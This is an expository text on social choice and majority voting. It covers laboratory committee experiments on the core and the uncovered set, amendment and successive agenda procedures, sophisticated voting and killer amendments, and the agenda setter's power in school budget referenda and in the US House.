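*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) reports the classic experiments. Groups of five chose a point on a plane, and each member earned more money the closer the group's choice was to their own assigned point. Discussion began from a point at the edge of the plane that suited nobody. Members proposed amendments and voted on them until a majority agreed to stop.

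In one series of Fiorina and Plott's committee experiments, a member's ideal point was the core, and the committees' choices clustered tightly around it. In another, they moved that ideal point slightly, which emptied the core, but the choices were only a little more scattered. When a core existed, it predicted the choices best of the 16 theories they compared. No theory explained why choices still clustered when the core was empty, and they wondered whether the right theory had yet to be discovered. They also found that committees playing for low stakes behaved quite differently from those playing for high stakes.

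The way choices are presented can affect whether a committee picks the core. *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core for Majority Rule Voting*, a 1979 working paper by McKelvey and Ordeshook that preceded their article *Experiments on the Core* (1981), describes committees of five that had to pass or reject five bills. One combination of decisions was the core, but only 19 of 42 committees chose it. Members often traded votes on two bills at a time and lost track of the overall package. When the experimenters listed complete packages and asked for a single choice, all seven committees picked the core.

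But when McKelvey and Ordeshook tried another list, with 14 options, the core won in only about 60% of 30 trials. In seven of the 12 failures, the committee chose the same option, E. Only two options beat E, the core and one other, and each did so by three votes to two with the same three supporters. The majority that could have moved the committee to the core was hard to spot, and one of its members was reluctant because they ranked both options low and gained little from either.

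Committees chose the core less often when members could see one another's rankings (43% of the time) than when they could not (75%). McKelvey and Ordeshook suggest that members who could not see the rankings had to ask around, and so learned more about which options beat which. They acknowledge that they came up with such explanations after seeing the results, and the numbers of trials are small.

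Each of these committees made one decision, but instability over time means that the same group keeps changing its decision while its preferences stay the same. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, therefore had committees decide repeatedly, using two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements of ideal points. Where a core existed, outcomes drifted away from it during the experiment, and removing the core made no noticeable difference to stability.

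The drift is hard to reconcile with any theory in which members care only about their own earnings. When a five-member committee has a core, every move away from it leaves at least three members with less money. If the committee leaves the core, at least one member must have voted for less money, either by mistake or because they wanted something else.

### Do committees choose uncovered policies?

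Fiorina and Plott's 16 theories did not include the uncovered set, which Miller introduced to the study of majority voting in 1980, two years after they published. For a long time, theorists could locate it only in the simplest policy spaces. McKelvey suggested laying a fine grid over the plane and checking which points reach all the others in one or two majority votes, but few researchers had enough computing power. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that does this. In Fiorina and Plott's series without a core, 12 of the 15 committees chose policies inside the uncovered set, and another chose one just outside it. *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making* (Grofman and Godfrey, 2014) puts the share inside the set at 90% across nearly a dozen earlier experiments.

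Finding outcomes in the uncovered set is stronger evidence for the theory when the set is small. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, ran new experiments with committees of five, who exchanged anonymous messages by computer, and groups of 35, who used paper and could say little or nothing to each other. In one arrangement of five ideal points, the uncovered set filled about 64% of the Pareto-efficient area, so a committee that picked efficient policies at random would usually have chosen a policy inside it. Moving a single ideal point reduced this share to 18%. Outcomes across the experiments were overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, and they moved with it when preferences changed. But they were not always stable, because majorities could still replace one uncovered policy with another.

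Other central targets fit the outcomes equally well. The strong point is the policy with the smallest win set, so the fewest rivals can beat it. Grofman and Godfrey note that policies near it account for the same 90% of outcomes. In two dimensions, the strong point is the average of the voters' ideal points, each weighted by the share of median lines that pass through it. For the budget committee, these shares are proportional to the angles of the triangle, so the member at (0,0) has a weight of one half and the others have one quarter each. This puts the strong point at (1,1), the original status quo. It is only 0.24 from the centre of the yolk, and in larger groups the two are usually too close to distinguish in experiments. Neither theory describes the sequence of proposals that leads members to such a policy.

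### Fairness as a rival explanation

A central policy is also attractive because it tends to pay everyone a similar amount. Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, argues that committees were looking for fair outcomes, which happened to lie in the uncovered set. He also doubts that people can reason as far ahead as the theory requires, since researchers took more than two decades to write a program that could find the set.

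To separate the two explanations, he changed which policies paid members equally while leaving the uncovered set where it was. He could do this because the uncovered set depends only on how each member ranks the policies, whereas equality depends on how much money each member receives. The uncovered set contained 94% of the committees' decisions when the equal policies lay inside it, and 4% when they lay outside.

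This is stronger evidence than the earlier successes, because the two theories made different predictions and one of them failed almost completely. But it doesn't show that fairness keeps parliaments near the centre. Five people dividing an experimenter's money can easily see what an equal outcome would be and have little reason to dispute it, whereas legislators disagree about what is fair, answer to voters and parties, and can't look up each other's gains in a payoff table.

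Discussion also complicates the comparison. Woon, Ilin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discussion and the Fairness of Majority Rule* that talking lets a minority appeal to the majority's sense of fairness, but also helps a majority organise against the minority. Five people in a laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to a chamber of several hundred, where a small yolk would keep most outcomes central even if nobody cared about fairness.

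The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that outcomes scatter across the whole space once the core disappears. But in the committees described here, no single member decided what the others could vote on. Bianco and colleagues, for instance, chose each proposer at random and let a majority decide when to stop, so an extreme proposal that passed could soon be put to a vote against a more central one.

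## Voting by agenda, sincere and sophisticated

The laboratory committees could usually keep amending a policy until a majority agreed to stop. Parliaments more often work through a fixed list of options in a set order, called the agenda, and adopt the option that remains at the end. The power of the person who sets the order depends on the procedure and on whether members vote for what they prefer at each step or look ahead to where each vote leads.

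### Two procedures

A binary voting procedure has the form of a tree. At each fork, members vote between two branches and follow the one the majority chooses, until they reach a branch that ends in an option. The same option may appear at the end of several branches.

Under the amendment procedure, two options meet in the first vote, the winner meets the third option, and so on through the list. Under the successive procedure, members vote on one option at a time until they accept one, which ends the voting. If they reject all but the last option, it wins. With four options, the amendment procedure always takes three votes, while the successive procedure may end after one.

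The American Congress and the parliaments of Britain, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland use the amendment procedure. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists fourteen European countries whose parliaments use the successive procedure, including France, Germany, Italy, Norway and Spain. According to *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021), Anglo-American legislatures order proposals by a rule of precedence, while continental ones tend to take the most extreme proposal first. The economist Sean Horan warns that the two textbook procedures are less common than the literature suggests, and that other agendas in use can produce quite different outcomes.

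### One order, two outcomes

In the four-option profile from the first section, voter 1 ranks the options a, b, c, d, voter 2 ranks them d, a, b, c, and voter 3 ranks them b, c, d, a. Suppose the committee uses the amendment procedure with the order a, b, d, c. If everyone votes sincerely, a beats b, d beats a, and c beats d. The committee elects c, although all three voters prefer b to c.

A sophisticated voter considers what each vote will lead to. The voter works this out by starting with the last vote and reasoning backwards. At the last vote, members can simply vote for the option they prefer, because nothing follows.

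| Vote | On the ballot | Final outcomes at stake | Winner | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | a or c | a or c | a | 1, 2 |
| Third | b or c | b or c | b | 1, 2, 3 |
| Third | d or c | d or c | c | 1, 3 |
| Second, if a won the first | a or d | a or c | a | 1, 2 |
| Second, if b won the first | b or d | b or c | b | 1, 2, 3 |
| First | a or b | a or b | a | 1, 2 |

The committee now elects a. Only one ballot differs from what sincere members would have cast in the same votes. Voter 2 likes d best but votes for a in the second vote, because d would then lose to c, which voter 2 likes least.

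Robin Farquharson named sophisticated voting and first analysed it in full in a 1969 book, which draws heavily on a letter that Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105. He needed a stricter idea than ordinary equilibrium, because if all three members vote for d at every opportunity, none of them can change the result alone, so even that absurd pattern is an equilibrium. Farquharson therefore eliminated every strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, then repeated the test on those that remained. Richard McKelvey and Richard Niemi showed in 1978 how to find the outcome by working backwards through the tree. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) restates the result that this leaves exactly one outcome for any binary procedure when every voter has a strict ranking and the rules settle ties.

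### A shortcut for long agendas

The tree for the amendment procedure doubles in size with each added option. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast published a quicker method in a 1984 article, which grew out of the 1981 conference paper *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*. The method goes through the agenda from the last option to the first, keeping an option only if it beats every option kept so far. The last option kept is the sophisticated outcome.

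For the order a, b, d, c, the method keeps c, drops d because c beats it, keeps b because it beats c, and keeps a because it beats both b and c. The method works because a vote for an option that will lose later is in effect a vote for whatever will replace it, as a vote for d is here a vote for c.

With the order c, a, b, d, the method keeps d and then b, so b wins. With c, b, d, a, it keeps a and then d, so d wins. Option c cannot win under any order. To win, c would have to beat every other option kept, and it beats only d, so the method could keep only c and d. But b beats both, so the method would also keep b, which c does not beat.

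The table counts how many of the 24 possible orders elect each option.

| Winner | Sincere voting | Sophisticated voting |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 12 |
| b | 6 | 6 |
| c | 2 | 0 |
| d | 6 | 6 |

The totals are similar, but the advantage of a late position disappears. The option that enters last wins under 18 of the 24 orders with sincere voting and under none with sophisticated voting. The shortcut implies that, in general, the option that enters last can win against sophisticated voters only if it is a Condorcet winner, since otherwise the method will keep some option that beats it. A chair who wants to help a proposal therefore has to know whether the voters are sincere or sophisticated.

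### What the order of voting can achieve

Nicholas Miller showed in 1977 that if members vote sincerely under the amendment procedure, the setter can get any option in the top cycle and no other. In 1980 he proved that only uncovered options can win under sophisticated voting. Some uncovered options cannot win under any order.

Banks found the exact limit, now called the Banks set, and the shortcut makes his proof easy to follow. The options the shortcut keeps form a chain headed by the winner. No outside option beats every member of the chain, because the shortcut would have kept any option that did. Conversely, if no outside option beats every member of a chain, a setter can make the head of that chain win by putting its members at the end of the agenda, each entering before all the members it beats. The order of the earlier options doesn't matter.

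The successive procedure gives the setter more control over the outcome. Suppose the committee votes on whether to accept c, then d, then b, and gets a if it rejects all three. If the vote reached b, the committee would reject it, because voters 1 and 2 prefer a. Rejecting d therefore leads to a, so voters 2 and 3, who prefer d to a, would accept d. Rejecting c therefore leads to d, so voters 1 and 3, who prefer c to d, accept c in the first vote. The committee chooses c even though every voter looks ahead correctly and prefers b to c. Voters 1 and 3 would reject c if that led to b, but they cannot bind the majorities that would form in the later votes.

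This agenda reverses the order a, b, d, c, and it elects the option that sincere voters elected under the amendment procedure. The results match because sophisticated voters, working backwards through a successive agenda, make the same comparisons as sincere voters who start from the other end under the amendment procedure. They compare the last two options, then compare the winner with the option before it. Miller could therefore prove in 1977 that sophisticated voters using the successive procedure can elect any option in the top cycle.

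Sincere voting is harder to define under the successive procedure, because a member who rejects an option does not know what will replace it. Bredereck and colleagues assume that members accept an option only if they prefer it to everything still to come. Under that assumption the order c, d, b, a elects a, so foresight leaves two of the three members worse off. In other cases foresight helps the majority. If three voters rank the options a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b, then a is the Condorcet winner. But if a comes up first, only one sincere voter accepts it and the group then chooses b, whereas sophisticated voters accept a immediately.

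Barberà and Gerber extend the comparison of the amendment and successive procedures to rules that require more or less than a simple majority. Whatever the threshold, a setter can get every option under the successive procedure that is available under the amendment procedure, and sometimes more. Under both procedures, the voting order makes no difference to the outcome if and only if there is a suitably generalised Condorcet winner. Simple majority rule makes such cases as common as possible, but when the order does matter, no threshold always gives the setter the least power.

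Bredereck and colleagues used real-world preference data to test how often an agenda setter could exploit sincere voters. A computer could quickly search for an agenda that would make a chosen option win, but such an agenda very rarely existed. This fits the scarcity of cycles in surveys and ranked ballots. Both findings are weak evidence about bills and amendments, though, because preference data on those are hard to get.

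### Where the status quo comes in

An agenda setter in a legislature can seldom leave out the status quo. Shepsle and Weingast showed that if members know the whole agenda in advance and look ahead, the amendment procedure cannot produce an outcome that the status quo covers. If the status quo covered the winner, it would beat the winner and every option the winner beats, including all the others that the shortcut keeps. The shortcut would then have kept the status quo, and an option that loses to the status quo could not have won.

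For the budget committee, this limits where McKelvey's paths can lead. The argument that gave the four-radius bound also shows that the status quo of (1,1) covers every policy more than about 4.93 from the centre of the yolk. The 6.6 million cut to the school budget, at (−6.6, 1.0), is 7.77 from the centre, so no agenda announced beforehand can lead sophisticated members to that cut, however many proposals the agenda contains.

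A stricter limit applies if the status quo enters last, as it usually does in Britain and America, because the outcome is then either the status quo or something in its win set. Feld and colleagues point out that this holds for both sincere and sophisticated members, since all of them vote for the option they prefer in the final vote. In the budget committee, no policy that beats (1,1) cuts the school budget by as much as 1 million.

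With these four options, once the last place is fixed, the setter cannot change the result among sophisticated voters by reordering the others. If a enters last, d wins. If b or c enters last, a wins, and if d enters last, b wins. The setter can still change the result by leaving options out. If d is the status quo and b is left off the list, c wins, although c cannot win under any order of the full list.

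These limits disappear if the setter reveals each proposal only after the previous vote. Feld and colleagues think members then have no real choice but to vote sincerely.

### Killer amendments

Testing whether legislators look ahead is difficult because roll calls record their votes but not their preferences. In a study of votes in the House of Representatives in 1977, James Enelow and David Koehler concluded that sophisticated voting occurs. Other scholars found little sign of it in similar cases. Most of this work infers members' preferences from interest-group ratings or from their other votes. Clinton and Meirowitz (2003), in *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*, object that such measures may already reflect the strategic behaviour they should help detect.

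Much of the dispute concerns killer amendments, which cause the defeat of a bill that would otherwise have passed. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006) sets out three conditions for such an amendment. A majority must prefer the bill to the status quo, a majority must prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority must prefer the status quo to the amended bill. Together these preferences form a cycle. Sincere members adopt the amendment and then defeat the bill. If members look ahead, those who like the amended bill best vote against the amendment, because they prefer the original bill to the status quo. A killer amendment should therefore always fail when members know one another's preferences and feel free to act on them.

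The most disputed case is a 1956 bill to help pay for school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed withholding the money from any state that did not comply with the Supreme Court's decisions on segregated schools. Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records that the House adopted the amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192. The House then defeated the amended bill by 224 to 194.

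William Riker saw a cycle here. His account, retold in Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013), divides the House into three groups. In the standard form of the account, the groups have these rankings.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
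| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

On these rankings, northern Democrats brought about their own worst outcome by voting for the amendment. Riker gave two explanations, which Mackie (2003) compares in *Assuming irrational actors*. The first was that either there was a genuine cycle or opponents of school aid voted for the amendment as a trick to defeat the bill. In the second, Riker dropped the claim of a natural cycle, revised the estimates of what members wanted, and asked why supporters of both aid and desegregation had not voted the amendment down. He answered that their constituents would not have accepted a vote against desegregation, which is easy to notice and hard to explain.

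Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers offered a third account in 1990. They questioned whether most southern Democrats had supported the bill even before Powell's amendment. If most had not, the original bill might also have lost to the status quo, in which case there was no cycle and the amendment did not cause the bill's defeat.

The House never voted on the original bill in 1956, so the evidence on whether it would have passed is indirect. In 1957 the House killed a school-aid bill without the Powell amendment by 208 votes to 203, which seems to favour Krehbiel and Rivers, although an election had changed the membership in between. But Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Lawrence Evans and colleagues found the Democratic whips' advance count of how members meant to vote on the 1956 bill. It listed enough southern Democrats as supporting the bill, or leaning that way, for it to have passed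 easily without the amendment. The count is better evidence than the 1957 vote because it concerns the same bill and the same members, though they might not have voted as they told the whips they would.

The records do not show why northern Democrats supported the amendment. Mackie argues that the 1957 vote refutes Riker's second explanation, because the same legislators voted strategically against a desegregation amendment that year. If fear of their constituents had kept them from voting strategically in 1956, it should have done so again in 1957.

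Perhaps they did not expect the amendment to be fatal. Clinton and Meirowitz tested this with a statistical model of 452 roll calls from the period, including five on school aid between 1956 and 1960. If members foresaw the bill's defeat, they should have treated a vote for the amendment as a vote for no aid. A model that required them to do so fitted the record much worse than one that did not, though Republicans came closest to voting this way. The test assumes that members' preferences did not change over those years. It concerns what members expected, not whether there was a cycle, so it is compatible with the whips' count.

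Before the vote, The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment* warned that an amended bill could pass the House on northern votes and then be blocked by southern members in the Senate. Members who shared that view faced a longer voting tree than the one in Riker's account, with the decisive vote in the Senate. A Powell amendment did not always defeat a bill in the House. In 1960 members adopted another one by 218 to 181, according to Voteview, and then passed the bill by 206 to 189.

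Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched House roll calls from 1953 to 2004 for bills that failed after a successful amendment. They found five likely killer amendments, four of them new to the literature. The five cases scholars had identified earlier, including Powell's, all concerned race. Jenkins and Michael Munger had examined two of these, from the Reconstruction era, in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003). One involved a bill to compensate the College of William and Mary. The House voted on the original bill two months after defeating the amended one, so the record includes a comparison that is rarely available and is missing for Powell's amendment in 1956.

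The rarity of successful killer amendments does not show whether members look ahead. They would be rare if few bills produced cycles, but also if cycles were common and members regularly recognized that an amendment would defeat the bill and voted it down.

### When members do not know one another's preferences

Voter 2 gave up d in the earlier example because c was certain to beat it. Suppose instead that voter 2 thinks d has a probability p of beating c, and values d at 1, c at 0 and a at some u between 0 and 1. Voting for a is worth u, since a will beat c, and voting for d is worth p on average. Voter 2 should abandon d only if u is greater than p. This choice depends on voter 2's guesses about the other members and the strength of voter 2's preferences, neither of which appears in the preference profile.

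Kleiner and Moldovanu (2017), in *Content-Based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, study voting when all members have single-peaked preferences and each knows only their own. They identify conditions on the voting tree under which sincere voting is an equilibrium whatever members believe about each other, and no member would regret voting sincerely after learning the others' preferences.

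Suppose a committee uses the successive procedure to choose a low, middle or high tax rate, and votes on the low rate first. A member who likes the middle rate best can safely reject the low one. The high rate can win the next vote only if a majority likes it best, and that majority would have rejected the low rate without this member's vote. If the committee votes on the middle rate first, a member who likes the low rate best and the high rate least has to guess which of those two would win if the middle rate lost.

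The continental custom of starting with the most extreme proposal thus has a practical justification. In *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees*, Kleiner and Moldovanu extend the idea to options that can be arranged as a branching tree but not on a line, with each vote dividing the remaining options into two connected parts. Sincere and strategic voting again coincide. Both results depend on preferences structured enough to prevent cycles, so they do not apply to a committee with the rankings of the four-option profile.

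The order of voting affects how to read voting records. In *Insincere voting under the successive procedure*, the political scientist Bjørn Erik Rasch found that successful insincere voting was very rare in the Norwegian parliament, but cautioned that this did not mean its members were unsophisticated. If the order of voting gives members no reason to vote insincerely, those who look ahead will cast the same votes as those who do not.

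## The power to propose

An agenda setter may control more than the order of votes. A committee chair may also choose the options, as do the organisers of public consultations on AI. A school board may put a single budget to the voters, who must accept it or live with the fallback. A party leader may keep a bill from reaching a vote. One person often holds several of these powers, but each power has different limits. Someone who orders the votes has to work with the options that others supply, whereas someone who chooses the options can leave out a Condorcet winner. A take-it-or-leave-it offer is more powerful when the fallback is worse for the voters. The power to block can preserve the status quo but cannot change it.

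### One offer and a bad fallback

Suppose a town votes on its school budget, and each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their ideal point. The median voter wants 50 million. The superintendent, who alone can make a proposal, wants 100 million. If the proposal fails, the budget stays at 20 million.

The median voter, who wants 50, will accept any proposal between 20 and 80 because it is closer to 50 than the status quo of 20 is. Voters who want more than 50 will accept it too, because the point halfway between 20 and the proposal is below 50. The superintendent can therefore get almost 80. If the status quo were 45, the superintendent could get only about 55.

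| Status quo | Largest budget that can pass | Distance of the result from the median voter's ideal point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 100 | Almost 50 |
| 20 | Almost 80 | Almost 30 |
| 45 | Almost 55 | Almost 5 |
| 50 | No increase can pass | 0 |
| 65 | No increase can pass | 15 |

When the fallback is below 50, each million taken off it adds a million to the budget voters will approve. The median voter is barely better off than if the vote had failed, and the superintendent captures nearly all the gain. There is no cycle here, and 50 would win by Black's theorem if anyone could propose a rival budget, so the superintendent's power comes entirely from being the only person who can propose one.

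Romer and Rosenthal (1978) introduced the model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They concluded that most voters may be better off if the setter can levy a modest tax without their approval, because the setter can then no longer threaten to leave them without the service. In the 1970s Congress was considering bills that would have required federal programme budgets to be justified from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this might raise spending on programmes that a majority did not want to lose.

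Their other example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, although the best size for the new bridge need not depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve more than any of them wants to spend. The example also shows that the setter may have to satisfy someone other than the median voter. When voters' preferences are not symmetrical around their ideal points, the decisive voter can change with the fallback, so the setter needs to know more than what the median voter likes best.

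### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model because its school districts had very different fallbacks, for reasons that had little to do with their current needs. A district needed voters' approval to spend more than roughly its 1916 budget plus 6% growth a year. By 1971 that limit had grown almost 25-fold, but many districts had started from so small a base that their fallback was still zero or close to it. If setters exploit bad fallbacks, these districts should have spent more than otherwise similar districts with higher fallbacks.

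*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal 1982) summarises early studies in which models that included the fallback explained spending significantly better than the standard median-voter model did. The setter's threat was strongest where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open. Voters had reason to take it seriously, since some districts that failed to pass a budget closed their schools for several months.

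The simplest version of the model did less well. A setter who knew exactly what voters wanted and who would turn out would ask for the most that could pass, so every proposal would pass narrowly. Of the 111 districts that Ladha and colleagues examined, only 69 passed a budget at the first attempt in 1971. Another 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three and four needed four. These failures do not refute agenda control, because a setter who is unsure of turnout and can try again may do well to propose a large budget first and then reduce it. But Ladha and colleagues found no sign that setters learned from the votes they lost. Voters also seemed largely unaware of state aid to their schools, which made the fallback look worse than it was and so helped the setter.

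Districts with different fallbacks may also differ in ways that a statistical model misses, so a change in the rules provides better evidence. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used such a change to test the theory again in *The twilight of the setter?*. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon gave its districts a "safety net" that let them spend at least as many dollars as in the previous year if a vote failed. Corcoran and colleagues found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

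District size also seems to matter. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied budget votes in 544 New York districts in 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) reports that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks in the early 1980s to get more than the median voter wanted to spend.

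### A series of offers to voters who look ahead

In these models, voters judge each proposal on its own, even if another may follow. If voters look ahead, an agenda announced in advance cannot produce an outcome that the status quo covers, as the last section explained. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that this limit can disappear if the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote.

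In their model, a single setter makes every proposal over a known number of rounds. In each round, the members vote between the proposal and the current policy, and the winner becomes the current policy for the next round. The winner of the last round takes effect. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The setter cannot promise to make or withhold any later proposal.

Their main example is the four-option profile with the options relabelled. Voter 1 ranks the options a, b, c, d, voter 2 ranks them d, a, b, c, and voter 3 ranks them b, c, d, a. The setter has no vote and ranks the options c, d, a, b. The status quo is b, which all three voters prefer to the setter's favourite, c.

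Since b covers c, no agenda announced in advance can make c win. The best outcome the setter can get is d, which wins if the setter announces that the committee will vote on d first and then on a. If the committee rejected d, b would face a in the second vote and lose. Voters 2 and 3 prefer d to a, so they accept d.

With three rounds and no announcement, the setter gets c. The table shows why, working backwards from the last round. In that round, the setter will propose his or her favorite among the options that beat the current policy, so b would be replaced by a, a by d, and d by c.

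| Current policy | Outcome with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | a | d | c |
| a | d | c | c |
| d | c | c | c |
| c | c | c | c |

In the first round the setter proposes a. If a passes, the committee will be at a with two rounds left and will end at c. If a fails, the committee will still be at b with two rounds left and will end at d. The vote between a and b therefore decides whether the committee ends at c or d. Voters 1 and 3 prefer c, so they vote for a, even though b is voter 3's favourite option and a is the one voter 3 likes least. The next two proposals, d and then c, pass with the same two votes for the same reason.

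All three voters would be better off if they rejected every proposal and kept b. They can't agree to do so, because in the last round voters 1 and 2 would gain by replacing b with a.

The result depends on the choice being what Ali and colleagues call manipulable, meaning that for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. They prove that, with a finite list of options, strict rankings and enough rounds, the setter is certain to get that favourite from any starting point if and only if the choice is manipulable. One fewer round than the number of options is always enough, because each extra round moves the outcome at least one place up the setter's ranking until it reaches the top.

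The setter fails when some policy cannot be improved in this way. Suppose that majorities in the example preferred d to b, d to c and c to a, so that d was the Condorcet winner. The setter could still get c by announcing a vote on c and then one on a, leaving d out, but only if the announcement were binding. Otherwise, if the members rejected c, the setter would propose d next, because d would pass and the setter prefers it to a. Knowing this, the members reject c and get d, so the setter is worse off for being free to choose each proposal later.

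Extra rounds also add nothing in the school budget example, because once the budget has gone from 20 to almost 80, a majority will oppose any further increase. But manipulability is common when a decision has more parts. In the spatial model it almost always holds in three or more dimensions, and it also holds for any decision once the setter can attach payments to particular voters or districts. A setter who faces resistance on one issue may therefore gain by bundling it with others, even issues already settled the way the setter wanted.

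So the belief that voters' foresight limits the agenda setter's power attributes to foresight a limit that comes partly from announcing the agenda, which prevents the setter from responding to events. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* also challenges this belief, by showing that agendas have more influence over strategic voters once the theory is extended beyond the amendment procedure.

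The setter's power also depends on the deadline. Ali and colleagues cite work by Diermeier and Fong and by Anesi and Seidmann in which the rounds can go on forever and the prospect of endless reconsideration severely limits the setter. A setter would therefore prefer a moderate number of rounds to a single round or an open-ended process, and has a reason to invent a deadline where none exists. The members must also trust their predictions several votes ahead. Voter 3 is unlikely to vote for a, the worst option on the list, without being sure of what comes next.

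### The flying club

Sometimes there are too many options to vote on one by one, so the setter has to group them. In the 1970s the members of a large flying club had to decide which aircraft the club should have, and how many. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. They were to meet once and decide by majority vote. Two members, Michael Levine and Charles Plott, had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, as they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978).

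Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, argued that the way an agenda groups options strongly influences what a group chooses, and that this influence is regular enough to model mathematically. The four-option profile shows how this can happen. Suppose the committee first votes between two pairs of options and then chooses within the winning pair. Each member has to judge a pair as a whole, perhaps by whether it contains their favourite option or their least favourite.

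| First vote | Winner if members look for their favourite | Winner if members avoid their least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| a and b, or c and d | a | a |
| a and c, or b and d | b | b |
| a and d, or b and c | d | b |

Whoever chooses the pairs can produce three different winners if members vote for the pair containing their favourite, but the last row shows that the plan may fail if the setter misjudges how members choose. Grouping options can even eliminate a Condorcet winner, which changing the order of head-to-head votes can never do. For example, if three members have a, b and c as their respective favourites and all rank m second, m beats each of the other options by two votes to one. But if the first vote is between the pair a and b and the pair c and m, the first two members vote for the pair containing their favourites, which eliminates m.

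The club meeting is weak evidence by itself because it happened once, nobody could repeat it with another agenda, and the people who studied the agenda had an interest in the result. Levine and Plott therefore also ran several series of laboratory experiments. They concluded that one can control a group's decision through the agenda alone within some range of circumstances, but that the limits of this range were still unknown.

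Several theories implied that an agenda would matter less if members could talk to each other. Cohen, Levine and Plott designed an experiment to encourage discussion and found that the agenda was still a predominant factor in the outcome.

### Committees with a powerful chair

*Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) reports an experiment in which some committees of five had a convener who alone could propose amendments. The members were business students choosing a point on a plane, and they earned credit towards their course grades by doing better than students in the same position on other committees. Without a convener, majority rule had a core at one member's ideal point, and the committees' choices were on average only about 2 units from it.

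Eight committees had a convener whose ideal point was 131 units from this core. Their choices moved an average of about 50 units towards the convener, roughly along the line between the two points. Kormendi and Plott had predicted that choices would fall on this line, because the convener would block any move back along it and the other members would vote down any move forward. The theory did not predict how far a committee would go. One committee stayed at the original core, and another moved about 85 units.

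Under the take-it-or-leave-it model, these conveners would have gained much more. If a committee failed to agree, the outcome was a distant point that every member liked less than the convener's ideal point, so the convener should have been able to get that ideal point with one firm offer. But the members could discuss other possibilities before the final vote, and a convener who can make another proposal may struggle to convince them that the current one is final.

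Control over the order of votes alone can be valuable even where, in theory, it should have no value. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, had committees of three vote on three proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the others. Selfish members would reject all three proposals in any order. Nobody would help to pass the last proposal, so members would gain nothing later by helping to pass the second, and the same reasoning applies to the first. However, if all three passed, each member would gain two points overall.

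In practice members traded favours without being able to talk or make binding promises. When a chair chose the order and members could see each other's votes, those who stood to lose from a proposal voted for it 75% of the time if it came first, 51% if it came second and 28% if it came third. With a secret ballot the figures were 45%, 32% and 20%. Early proposals did better because their beneficiaries could still return the favour. Chairs put their own proposal first 61% of the time, and did so more often as they gained experience.

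Members whose proposals came last sometimes punished the chair, mainly when the ballot was secret, but not enough to make the tactic unprofitable. Under the secret ballot, chairs also returned favours more often than other members did. All these members knew one another's payoffs, but in a related experiment by Casella, preferences were private, and chairs used the order of proposals to signal which ones mattered most to them.

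### Keeping bills off the floor

The majority party in the American House of Representatives, like the conveners, can stop a proposal from coming to a vote. Cox and McCubbins (2005), in *Setting the Agenda*, argue that the majority party has acted as a cartel since the House adopted Speaker Thomas Reed's rules in 1890, using its control over nearly every stage of the legislative process to keep bills it dislikes off the floor.

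Suppose that policies lie on a line from 0 to 100, with the median member of the House at 50 and the median member of the majority party at 60. If members can freely amend any bill that reaches the floor, policy will move to 50. Most of the majority party would therefore rather keep a status quo anywhere between 50 and 70 than allow a vote. If the party can block bills, such a policy survives even though a majority of the House would replace it. A status quo of 75 does not survive, because most of the party would rather have 50 than 75 and will allow a vote.

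The majority party should therefore almost never lose a final vote on a bill that most of its members oppose. But such defeats may be uncommon even if the party blocks nothing. Suppose that the minority party's median member is at 20, that nobody can keep a bill off the floor, and that existing policies are spread evenly along the line. Most of the minority party would vote against moving policy to 50, and lose, whenever the status quo was between 0 and 50. Most of the majority party would do so only when it was between 50 and 70. The minority would lose two and a half times as often because its members are farther from the centre of the House. Showing that procedure matters therefore requires evidence that the majority party loses less often than its members' preferences would predict, and that prediction depends on where the status quo was on each bill.

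Keith Krehbiel and other scholars who favour non-partisan theories also ask why members at the centre of the House would accept rules that deny them the policies they want, when they could join the minority and force a bill to the floor. Cox and McCubbins reply that in a busy legislature somebody has to decide what gets a vote, and that a party is well placed to capture that power.

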